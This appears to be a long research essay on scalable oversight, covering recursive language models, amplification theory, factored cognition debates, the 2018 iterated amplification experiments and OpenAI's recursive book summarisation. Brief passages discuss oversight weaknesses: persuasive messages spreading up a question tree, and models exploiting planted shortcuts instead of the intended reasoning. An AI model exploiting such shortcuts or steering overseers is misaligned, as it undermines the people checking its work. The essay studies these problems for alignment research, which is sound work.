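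Xu and colleagues also prove that, past some input length, a divided system of weak models outperforms a single strong model. The proof assumes that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length, while each chunk adds only a bounded amount of loss. Their measurements support the first assumption for models from 2024, but newer models may handle longer inputs before their loss grows this fast. The second assumption holds only if the task can be split at all, which is uncertain for something like the narrator question. Xu and colleagues can't observe task noise directly, so they estimate it from how much the divided system's outputs differ from those of a single pass.

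For a human-imitating predictor, S would have to measure agreement with a person who had read everything. Researchers could compute S on a short story but not on a trillion-word latent.

### Recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of split to the model. Their recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary language model inside a program that keeps the long input out of its context window. It works as follows:

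1. The program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one command to the next. It also provides a function for calling another copy of the model.
2. The main model receives only a description of the input, such as its length and first few words, and how to access the rest.
3. The model writes code. The code can print a passage, search for a word, cut the input into pieces or call a copy on each piece, and it can save the results in new variables.
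4. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of anything it printed. The model then writes more code.
5. When the model assigns a value to a variable reserved for the final answer, the program returns that value.

For the contradiction question, the model could write one loop that calls a copy to list the claims in each chapter and another that calls a copy to compare every pair of claims on the same subject. A ten-line program can launch thousands of calls this way. In many earlier systems, the main model had to write out each sub-task itself, so its output limit capped the number of sub-tasks. The final answer is stored in a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write in a single call.

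Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls allowed. At depth 0 the model can write code but not call copies. At depth 1 the copies are ordinary language models, and at greater depths they are RLMs that can call further copies.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the main model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, on four tasks:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens.
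- **BrowseComp-Plus** has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents among 1,000, or 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
- **OOLONG** requires the model to classify almost every line of a 131,000-token input by meaning and then combine the classifications.
- **OOLONG-Pairs** uses shorter inputs of 32,000 tokens but asks about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length.

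They compared RLMs with GPT-5 alone and with several kinds of agent. One used compaction, one combined code execution with keyword retrieval, and one was the open-source coding agent OpenCode, which received the input as a file. Scores are percentages.

| Method (GPT-5) | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
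| Code and retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| OpenCode with input as a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the input outside the context window. An RLM that cannot call copies of itself does nearly as well as one that can, and OpenCode does as well as either. The calls matter on the other two tasks, because without them the model has to classify lines by keywords. On OOLONG, it then scores lower than GPT-5 reading the text directly. Running summaries did not improve results on OOLONG-Pairs, as the contradiction example suggests, because a summary drops entries before the model has found the entries they pair with.

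A depth-1 RLM run on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG, a depth-1 run averaged $0.43, about three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the plain model, but a few runs that went badly raised the average. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the mean cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

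Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 43.5 on OOLONG at depth 0, 48.0 at depth 1 and 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion passed on to its copies. They also had to add a warning to its instructions, because it would otherwise make thousands of calls for basic tasks. Models sometimes returned their plan as the final answer.

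In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reran two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both models scored 100% unaided at finding a single phrase in a long text. DeepSeek fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. In one run, the text contained an invented "magic number", and the model answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another, the model spent over twelve minutes rechecking a simple tally. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek scored 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers and put them in the wrong format.

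These were single runs of 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. Wang's OOLONG inputs were also at most about 65,000 tokens long. The results are still a useful corrective to the GPT-5 scores. Splitting an input that a model can already handle adds chances for error, and extra depth seems to help only if the model manages its own calls reliably.

Models are also inconsistent at choosing a split. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. Running it as an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints on how to decompose the problems raised the two scores to 65.6% and 32.0%. On OOLONG, the first split the model tried affected the final result, even though the model often recovered from a bad one.

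One attractive feature of RLMs for amplifying human judgement is that the split is a short program, which a person can read even when the input is far too long. However, the tests measure only whether the answer is correct. A program that classifies lines by keyword would score well on data where the keywords happen to work, even though a person asked to approve it might reasonably refuse.

### What recursion can compute

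The test results show what current models manage. A separate theoretical question is what recursion could achieve if every call were perfect. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model with two special operations. One pauses the current text and starts a fresh context for a subtask. The other ends the subtask and adds only its answer to the paused text, discarding the working. They define local space as the length of the longest single context and let it grow as S(n) for an input of length n. For any S(n) at least as large as n,

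$$\mathrm{TIME}\big(2^{O(S(n))}\big)\subseteq \mathrm{RM}\big(O(S(n)),\infty,\infty\big)$$

With local space proportional to S(n) and no limit on depth or total work, recursive models can solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in S(n). A model that writes all its reasoning in one growing context would need an exponentially longer context to do the same.

One proof turns a long computation into many small questions. The symbol that a computer's memory holds at a given position and step can be worked out from a few facts about the previous step. Each of those facts becomes a subtask, which is split in the same way, back to the start of the computation. A subtask has to store only the input, the step number and the position, and even an enormous step number takes little space to write down.

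This result depends on the depth of recursion. With contexts of polynomial length, a model that never calls itself can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. If recursion depth has a fixed limit, the model can solve the problems in PSPACE, the same class as debate with optimal play. Yang and colleagues prove that keeping a running summary is as powerful as fixed-depth recursion, and that no other way of managing a single context does better. With unlimited depth, the model can solve the problems in EXPTIME, the class solvable in exponential time, which most theorists believe is larger than PSPACE.

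A 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve logic puzzles by recursive backtracking got 64% right on puzzles harder than any it had trained on, where guessing gives 50%. This is some evidence that the procedure carried over to harder puzzles, though the model's accuracy was much lower than the 98% it reached on easy ones.

The theorem requires S(n) to be at least n, so each context has room for the whole input. The result therefore concerns long reasoning about an input that fits, and Yang and colleagues point out that recursion does not shorten what a call has to read. If the answer is somewhere in a huge text, the model needs another way to find it.

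One such way is to use pointers, which are references to texts that a person or model can pass on without opening, like the variable that holds the input in an RLM. With pointers, someone can ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in this book?" without copying the book into the question. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Evan Hubinger remarks that adding pointers takes amplification from EXPTIME to R, the class of problems that some program can solve in finite time. He calls this a substantial jump "with very unclear practical implications". He also notes that a related scheme, in which a model trades on what a human will come to believe, depends on every tree of arguments having a summary short enough for the human to read. Pointers might relax that requirement, because the human could use the model to understand material they had not opened.

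### From computation to judgement

The theorems don't show that a human judgement can be split. They assume that some program already solves the problem, and they show how to spread that program over many small contexts. Nobody has a program for deciding whether a careful reader would trust a narrator, and anyone who did could run it instead of relying on human judgement.

A universal split of this kind would also be useless for oversight. Suppose we had a program for judging narrators, and a huge number of people carried it out, each answering a question like "Which symbol is in position 40,112 at step nine million?" Even if everyone meant well and answered correctly, no one would have judged a narrator. The program would determine the verdict, and the people couldn't tell if the program was bad. For the verdict to reflect human standards, each piece must be large enough to mean something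 to the person who handles it.

The theorems also assume that every call returns a correct answer. If each call has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a chain of a thousand calls is error-free only about 37% of the time. Redundancy and checking can improve on this if someone can recognise a wrong answer to a subtask.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the best-known attempt to divide human thinking in this way, accepts the first point. People exchanging short questions and answers can in principle carry out any algorithm, so if the method fails on a problem, it will be because people working in short stretches could not come up with the algorithm it needs.

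### Does hard thinking come apart?

Stuhlmüller's project, factored cognition, was the main work of the non-profit Ought in 2018. A participant receives a question in an isolated workspace and has a limited time, such as 15 minutes. They can answer it, open pointers to longer material or ask sub-questions, which other participants receive in their own workspaces. Each question has a budget that limits how large its tree of sub-questions can grow. The short time limit prevents participants from building up an understanding of the problem without writing it down, so all the reasoning is on record and a model can learn to imitate it step by step.

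Some kinds of thinking are well suited to decomposition. To estimate an unknown quantity, people can estimate upper and lower bounds for its components and combine them. Stuhlmüller was also relatively optimistic about reasoning from causes to effects. His hardest case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that page has solved dozens of easier problems and acquired concepts and hunches along the way. Participants with 15 minutes each would need an explicit replacement for that experience. He suggested starting from detailed written representations of what each statement in the problem means, but admitted that he did not really know how to do it. Participants can also ask which approach to try before they try one, and he considered this ability to reason about how to split a problem perhaps the most important of all.

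Ought's evidence from this period is limited. In a separate project, Ought tried to predict people's slow, considered judgements, but found it hard to make any non-trivial predictions from the data it had collected. That result is more about automating the participants than dividing the work, and it has little bearing today because the language models of 2018 were much weaker than current ones.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objected that Christiano's scheme left too much open. He thought that each of Christiano's replies addressed one difficulty in a way that would make another worse, and he could not see any single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. The size of the pieces is one example. Giving each person five minutes makes their reasoning easy to inspect and imitate, but leaves the textbook problem out of reach.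 Giving each person a month would bring it back within reach, but one person would again do most of the thinking.

John Wentworth's objection draws on how people already work together. He accepts that some problems divide well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets, but doubts that problems in general do. A recursive scheme has to divide each part and then the parts of that part, and a single part that people can't divide is enough to spoil the result. If one member of a group of a hundred solved the problem alone, that would not count as success, because the aim is for nobody to need more than a small piece.

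Wentworth also worries that persuasive messages could reach the top of the tree whether or not they are true. Someone far down the tree might ignore their question and reply with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the next person finds the argument persuasive, they pass it on. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those people were most inclined to forward. This could happen even if everyone involved was honest and trying to help.

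Wei Dai replied that human organisations are a poor guide, because much of their inefficiency comes from members with different interests. Copies of one person would share the same goals, and labour in the tree would be almost free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who were basically on the same side, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People with shared goals still need information about each other's costs. One shared house, early in the pandemic, spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. It then switched to charging each housemate a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The housemates trusted each other, and the charge still saved them a great deal of argument. Dai did not dispute this, but pointed out that slow and costly coordination is less of a problem when labour is free. (He is sceptical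 of such trees overall, for this and other reasons.)

Dai seems right that the comparison with companies cannot settle the matter. But the worry about persuasive messages does not depend on people having different interests, so he has not answered it. For questions about a large Z, whoever receives an answer can partly address this worry by asking for the passages the answer relies on. That should work for a fact about rainfall, but it would help less with an overall impression, such as whether a narrator is honest, which may not rest on any particular passage.

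Steven Byrnes (2026) rejects this entire approach in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's name for amplification with repeated training.) Byrnes expects such systems to work too poorly to play an important role in either causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. He refers readers to Yudkowsky and Wentworth, and to his own essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. That essay's thesis would matter for the textbook problem. If the student has gained a changed way of thinking by the middle of the book, imitating many people who each start fresh will not reproduce it.

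Byrnes also describes a version of the difficulty for an AI that checks its plans against a learned imitation of its supervisor. Suppose the AI is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a term Byrnes made up. The supervisor would not know what the term means, so the imitation cannot evaluate the plan.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that the AI did not start with the concept either. It must have built the concept from simpler ones, so it could explain those to the imitated supervisor, who would either come to understand the plan or reject it as nonsense. This answer is reasonable for a concept a few definitions away from familiar ones, but a concept that takes half a textbook to explain raises Stuhlmüller's hardest case again. The same commenter thought that Yudkowsky's argument might prove too much, given that GPT-5.4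 Pro had probably solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection. But GPT-5.4 Pro is not a tree of human-imitating copies, so its success is weak evidence about what such a tree could do.

Learning the prior does not require everything Byrnes asks for. A tree that predicts from Z does not have to invent new concepts, because the search for Z can supply them, along with any explanations people need to apply them. The people in the tree still have to be able to use a concept in the time they have, and some concepts, like Barnes's dog breeds, may take practice that no text can replace.

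## Training upward from small inputs

Iterated amplification, a training procedure that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a predictor on easier tasks before harder ones. At each stage the predictor learns from answers that its earlier version helped to produce, so nobody has to label the harder tasks.

### The loop

Write f₀ for a predictor that has learned from human judgements on short inputs, and f₁, f₂ and so on for its successors. The procedure then runs as follows:

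1. People judge inputs short enough to read, and f₀ learns to give their answers.
2. People also work on inputs too long to read. They ask sub-questions about parts of the input, receive answers from the current predictor, and then answer the original question. A second model, H′, learns to predict which sub-questions they ask and what they finally answer.
3. H′ takes the people's place on a much larger set of long inputs. It writes the sub-questions, copies of the current predictor answer them, and H′ combines the results. This is the amplification step.
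4. The next predictor learns to give the same answers in a single call, which is the distillation step.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat on longer inputs, with the new predictor answering the sub-questions.

In practice these steps run in parallel, and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are one network at different points in its training. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) liken the human contributions to the base case and recursive step of a recursive program. Their example is a network that can already add and has to learn to multiply. People show it single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and how to rewrite 8 × 17 as 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. The network solves slightly harder problems by rewriting them, then trains on its solutions until it can answer those problems in one call. Eventually it can rewrite 384 × 19 as 300 × 19 + 84 × 19 and call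 itself on both products, without anyone giving it the answer, 7,296.

f₀ imitates people, H′ imitates how people split questions and combine answers, and each later predictor imitates H′ working with an earlier predictor. No training target comes from the recorded answers in D. If every demonstrator forgot to carry digits, the loop would produce a network that reliably makes the same mistake, and the training loss would not reveal it. Learning the prior asks for f to imitate people in this way, including their mistakes.

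Many questions have no other standard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the predictor can estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, but somebody has to weigh savings against worse service for one group of passengers. People make that decision when they combine the answers, and H′ learns it from them. Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an external measure of quality, a developer could drop the human and search for whatever predictor scored best.

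The training loop in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can identify smaller components of a task and can do very small instances themselves. Someone defending a computer network, for example, might separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact, then keep dividing each part until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answer is still a useful target for the next round of training.

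### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. Each consists of a context, such as a graph, and questions about it. They call the predictor X.

| Task | Question | Decomposition | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of one shuffle of 64 elements? | Apply half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
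| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Evaluate the variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a graph with 64 vertices and 128 one-way edges? | Find the first vertex on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
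| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing vertex x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |

A hand-written program played H, with no human involved, and H′ learned to imitate the program. Like a person facing a library, the program never saw the whole context. It could ask X sub-questions. It could also ask "primitive" questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an element, and immediately get the correct answer. Asking a primitive question is like a person reading one sentence.

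Suppose the question is where element x ends up after 13 shuffles. The program queries X for where six shuffles send x and gets y, then queries X for where six more send y and gets z. Finally, it looks up where one further shuffle sends z. X trains on the original question paired with this final answer. At first X answers at random, so the final answer is almost always wrong. But questions about two or three shuffles need only lookups, so X soon learns to answer them. The amplified answers then become correct for four to seven shuffles and, once X learns those, for 8 to 15. Two more rounds take X to 63 shuffles. Training included questions of every depth from the start, so it didn't need a schedule for increasing depth.

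The decomposition for shortest paths improves a guess by comparing it with another, instead of dividing the graph into smaller graphs. To find the first vertex on the path from x to y, the program queries X for a candidate. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are adjacent to x, the program returns the one X predicts is closer to y. This is enough for amplification as long as X can judge distances somewhat better than it can name the right vertex.

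For comparison, the researchers trained a model on correct answers to the same kinds of question, which took tens of millions of examples. The amplified version came close to the same performance with at worst a modest slowdown, while consulting the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. It needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training pair took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each pair about ten times, so generating the data took roughly as much computation as training on it.

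Training converged even though X's targets depended on X's own answers, which were nonsense at first. To steady the targets, the sub-answers came from a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches. The result also showed that a model can learn large tasks without labels for them, if the decomposition is sound and the smallest facts are right. Correct answers were used only in the lookups and the final scoring.

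However, the experiments cannot distinguish imitating H from answering correctly, because the program's decompositions were correct. A test with a flawed H would have been more informative about human-imitating predictors. Christiano and colleagues also say that their results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting problems, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. They expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations. They could also choose training questions that already covered all the sub-questions, whereas a developer who starts from the questions people care about would have to work out which sub-questions those lead to and train on them too.

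### One call or the whole tree

After training, a developer can answer a new question with one call to the last predictor or by running some or all of the tree. Suppose a latent consists of 1,000 chunks of 2,000 tokens, each composition task combines ten answers, and each answer is 200 tokens long. Running the full tree for one question then takes 1,000 leaf calls and 111 composition calls over three levels, for a total of 1,111. If a model also has to write the sub-questions for each composition, it needs another 111 calls.

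Distillation can replace this tree from the bottom up. Here f₁ handles a section of ten chunks, f₂ a section of 100, and f₃ the whole latent.

| Predictor at the leaves | Calls per question | Longest single input (tokens) | Total tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ (full tree) | 1,111 | 2,000 | 2.22 million |
| f₁ | 111 | 20,000 | 2.02 million |
| f₂ | 11 | 200,000 | 2.00 million |
| f₃ (one call) | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2.00 million |

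Full distillation cuts the number of calls by a factor of 1,111 and the text the models generate from about 222,000 tokens to 200. It hardly changes how much text they process, because a model still has to process the whole latent once. One call on two million tokens might take more computation than a thousand short ones, since attention computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the input's length. Full distillation also requires a model that can take in the entire latent, and there would be less reason to split the latent if that were easy.

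Distillation saves much more computation when every call works on the same short context, as in the 2018 tasks, because an undistilled tree would reread that context at every node. The benefit is similar for a long latent that many questions share. Christiano and colleagues split X into a part that encodes the context and a part that answers questions. Reusing the encoding made training about ten times faster.

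Distillation also takes compute up front. A training target for f₁, f₂ or f₃ takes ten calls to the previous predictor and one to combine the results. With 10,000 targets per level, three levels take 330,000 calls. If learning from the targets takes as much compute again, as it did in 2018, the total is equivalent to 660,000 calls, and the distilled model saves that much after about 600 questions. This estimate counts a long call the same as a short one, which makes distillation look more efficient than it is. Producing the 10,000 top-level targets with the full tree would take about 11 million calls, so it can make sense to distil during training even if the finished system will run a tree.

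Distillation can also fail. Evans and colleagues point out that a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct labels, and amplification makes the task harder because the network learns from its own answers. No model of any size can compress every exponentially large tree into a single call. They hope for something like AlphaZero, which distils a search over possible games into a network. The network plays imperfectly but impressively by human standards, and it plays better when it is allowed to search during the game.

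The tree is useful for oversight because a person can inspect its 1,111 answers, whereas a distilled predictor gives only one, which it may have reached by a different method. Christiano and colleagues treat the decomposition as an artefact of training. They want X to be free to find shortcuts that consider a problem as a whole, because solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient. That is a reasonable aim for capability, but trust in f₃ then depends on how well it matched amplified answers during training and on new inputs being similar to the training inputs.

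A compromise is to make the single call first and run the tree only when the predictor has low confidence. Evans and colleagues proposed this without testing it. The method depends on calibration, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. For a human-imitating predictor, "right" could mean agreeing with the tree, so a developer can measure calibration without knowing the true answers.

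### Choosing the split and when to move up

A fixed split, such as cutting every 2,000 tokens and merging in groups of ten, needs no demonstrations, and a person can approve it in advance, but it cannot adapt to the question. Learning the split from people is more flexible and, judging by the 2018 numbers, takes much less data than learning the whole task from examples. Christiano and colleagues expect the same for other tasks, since splitting a task is easier than solving it alone.

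The experts who produce the decompositions may need training too, because Evans and colleagues doubt that the way people usually solve mathematics problems would give the most useful ones. Part of the research would be to find out which decompositions help and teach experts to produce them. The 2018 experiments used a new model for each task, and most tasks split into smaller versions of themselves. But a question about a library might need a search, a comparison and a forecast within one tree, so one model would have to learn many kinds of split.

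The 2018 schedule started with problems of size 8 and raised the size, up to a maximum of 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified answers in its training data. This percentage excluded the "?" answers that the program returned when sub-answers were inconsistent, because those were easy to predict. After each increase, about half the questions were of the new size and the rest ranged from 8 up to that size. The model trained on correct answers needed a similar schedule, so the need for one isn't specific to amplification.

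The 85% measures X's agreement with the amplified system, so the rule still works when nobody knows the correct answers, but it cannot detect mistakes that X and the amplified system share. Moving up too early carries X's remaining errors into the next set of targets, and amplified answers at one depth were already slightly less accurate than X's own answers at the depth below. Each move also changes the inputs, because composition tasks contain more and more model-written text. Wu and colleagues encountered this shift when summarising books.

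### Training recursive models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work starts with better models but trains them on different targets. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected runs in which the far larger Qwen3-Coder acted as a recursive language model. This raised the small model's scores by a median of 28% across their four long-input tasks, although the training tasks came from unrelated domains. They focused on training the main model to write code and launch calls, reasoning that a model that answers sub-calls well is much like any good general-purpose reasoner. In the terms of the 2018 loop, they trained H′ but not X, used a stronger model in place of the human, and kept the tree at run time.

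*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when and how to delegate to copies of themselves. The agents learn this from a reward, without human demonstrations of how to split a task. The paper reports that the agents train more efficiently, handle tasks too long for their context window and generalise to tasks much harder than those in training.

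*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that in this kind of training, the subtasks an agent invents rarely have a known answer, although the final outcome can usually be checked, for instance by running tests on code. Rewarding solved subtasks also doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to create. The proposed method trains a single set of weights to decompose tasks, solve them and evaluate delegated work. Rewarding evaluation added little when subtasks were shallow and nearly independent, but helped when they depended on one another. The training targets are a correct final outcome and, for the subtasks, the model's own verdicts. In amplification, people instead provide targets for how tasks are split and for the subtasks that are not split further, and nothing checks the final answer.

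Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorems on recursion depth, also trained a small recursive model from scratch to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. They trained it on the search traces of an exact solver, so it had to learn correct reasoning as well as correct answers. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, it reproduced the full trace 38.5% of the time. The rate was 1.0% for a model that wrote the same search as one long chain of thought, and 5.6% for one that erased its intermediate work as it went.

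On positions like those in training, all three models named the right winner at least 96% of the time. When the researchers also required a valid proof, the chain-of-thought model fell to 81.6%, while the recursive model scored 96.9%. A developer who checked only final answers would have missed most of this difference.

In a follow-up, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, asked why recursion helps beyond the training distribution. Their models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, with exact answers as the target. Both learners saw the same executions. The chain-of-thought learner read the whole trace so far, while the recursive learner read only the active frame, meaning the text of the subtask in progress. With enough data, both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. The researchers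 then trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested on longer ones:

| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Their explanation is quite simple. Let t be a complete trace and Π(t) its active frame. A recursive model's prediction has the form g(Π(t)), so two traces with the same active frame must get the same prediction:

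$$\Pi(t)=\Pi(t') \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Pi(t))=g(\Pi(t'))$$

If g is right on every frame in the training data, it is right on any longer trace made up of those frames. This guarantee doesn't extend to new frames, and the recursive model's accuracy dropped at the greatest lengths, where some frames were longer than any it had trained on.

A chain-of-thought model can represent the same rule, but it can also use anything else in the trace. Yang and colleagues prove that if the model fits the training data with a rule shorter than the shortest frame-only rule, it will answer at least one training subtask differently when given that subtask alone. They tested this by planting shortcuts. In one test, a value returned deep inside the computation always matched the final answer during training but not afterward. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7%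 of the time. The recursive model, which did not have access to the value when it needed to answer, scored 87.3%. Across six such tests, the chain-of-thought model scored 0.3% to 14.7% and the recursive model 86.0% to 99.7%.

This is an argument for keeping at least part of the tree. A fully distilled f₃ reads the entire latent, so it could also rely on cues that played no part in the human judgements behind its training data. The comparison with the chain-of-thought model is loose, because that model writes out its steps and f₃ answers in one call, but answering in one call doesn't make f₃ any less prone to shortcuts.

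The argument relies on Yang and colleagues' assumption that the right answer to a subtask depends only on its frame. This assumption suits arithmetic better than reading. It is plainly true of double(2), but a person's view of a paragraph in a memoir may depend on what the narrator said six chapters earlier. If that earlier passage is outside the frame, isolating the subtask removes information the person would have relied on.

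## A worked case: summarising whole books

In the 2018 experiments, a short program stood in for the human. Three years later, Wu, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar approach with paid labellers and real novels. They describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, simplified by splitting the book with a fixed rule and starting training from the leaf tasks. Their GPT-3 models are long obsolete, but the project is still worth following closely because it ended with people reading the books in full and grading the summaries, which nobody could do for a trillion-word latent.

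### The tree for one novel

A program cuts the book into pieces of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. The model summarises each piece, then summarises the joined summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring pieces. It goes on merging, up to eight summaries at a time, until one is left. For a novel of 180,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Calls | Input to each call | Limit on output | Share of the novel behind each call |
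|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 400 | 600 tokens of the novel | 128 tokens | 0.25% |
| 1 | 34 | about 12 summaries | 192 tokens | 3% |
| 2 | 5 | about 7 summaries | 384 tokens | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 summaries | 384 tokens | 100% |

That makes 440 calls, 400 of them leaves. (The average book in the project was about half this long, with 200 leaves and 20 first-level merges.) The final summary has at most one token for every 625 in the novel. Since most of the computation happens at the leaves, Wu and colleagues saw little to gain from distilling the tree into a single call.

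Each call also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit. A leaf call has 2,048 tokens, of which about 1,300 are left after the passage and the answer, enough for ten full-length summaries. So the call that summarises piece 300 gets summaries of roughly pieces 290 to 299 and nothing from the opening chapters. This combines a merging tree with a running summary, so the leaves have to run in order instead of all at once.

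Every task in the tree is to shorten a passage of prose, and the team used one model for all of them. They had first tried separate models for the leaves and the first merges, but a single model worked better.

### What the labellers judged

Labellers gave two kinds of training data. In a demonstration, a labeller wrote a summary of the input to one node of the tree, and the model learned to imitate it. In a comparison, a labeller chose the better of two model-written summaries of the same input. A reward model learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then tuned the summariser to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model is closer to a human-imitating predictor than the tuned summariser is, because it predicts a labeller's judgement. The tuned summariser is optimised to write summaries that the reward model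 predicts labellers would prefer, which goes beyond imitating the summaries they wrote.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. For a merge, that text was a set of model-written summaries, so a merge should not be penalised for repeating a mistake from a leaf summary. Rewards did not pass between nodes. As with MONA, this removes any incentive for the model to use a leaf summary to sway later calls, but it also means that the model gets no reward for including the detail that the parent node will need.

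Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each merged summary against all the book text it covers, using the lower-level summaries as help and consulting the original when those were confusing. They expected that fewer errors would build up this way. The approach is also closer to amplification as Christiano describes it. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text and it would have made the labellers' work harder.

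The arrangement they settled on cut the human time per demonstration more than 50-fold. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a typical demonstration in the tree. In the time it took to produce 100,000 labels on pieces, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. However, a label on one piece is less useful than a label on a book, unless what the model learns from pieces carries over to books.

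### Training on the first few pages

To a large extent it did carry over. Training moved through three stages:

1. **First leaves.** The model trained only on the 10 to 13 opening pieces of each book.
2. **First subtree.** Labellers added the single merge that combines those pieces.
3. **Full tree.** Training drew on nodes from every level and every part of the book.

The team moved to the next stage whenever the summaries looked good enough, with no fixed threshold like the 85% rule of 2018. On whole books, the model that had stopped after the second stage did about as well as the ones trained on the full tree. In the novel above, the first subtree covers 3% of the text and contains no merge of merges, yet the model still handled levels 2 and 3.

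This is encouraging for the idea of training upward from small inputs, but summarisation is a favourable case because merge tasks are so similar to leaf tasks. The tasks in a forecasting tree would be more varied.

Training on the full tree was disappointing, and the last large model from that stage was noticeably worse than the one before it. A shift in the inputs may be one cause. Suppose that model A writes the leaf summaries, labellers judge merges of those summaries, and training on their judgements produces model B. When B runs the whole tree, it merges its own leaf summaries, which differ from those in the training data. Retraining on B's summaries produces model C, which has the same problem. The shift grows towards the top of the tree, where the inputs have passed through several altered levels, and towards the end of the book, because each call also receives earlier summaries.

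When the team tried starting reinforcement learning from the previous tuned model, the summaries lost variety, and at one point the model strongly favoured openings of the form "[X] reflects". A merge that receives twelve such summaries has an input that no labeller would have written. The team went back to starting each run from the latest imitation-trained model.

The researchers did not measure the shift systematically. Further training on leaves led to better-rated summaries at the next level, so the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones, at least for the first merge. Higher up, poor inputs also made the labels less reliable, since labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is a reason to delay training on high levels until the low ones are sound. But none of this explains why more full-tree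 data made the model worse at every level, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

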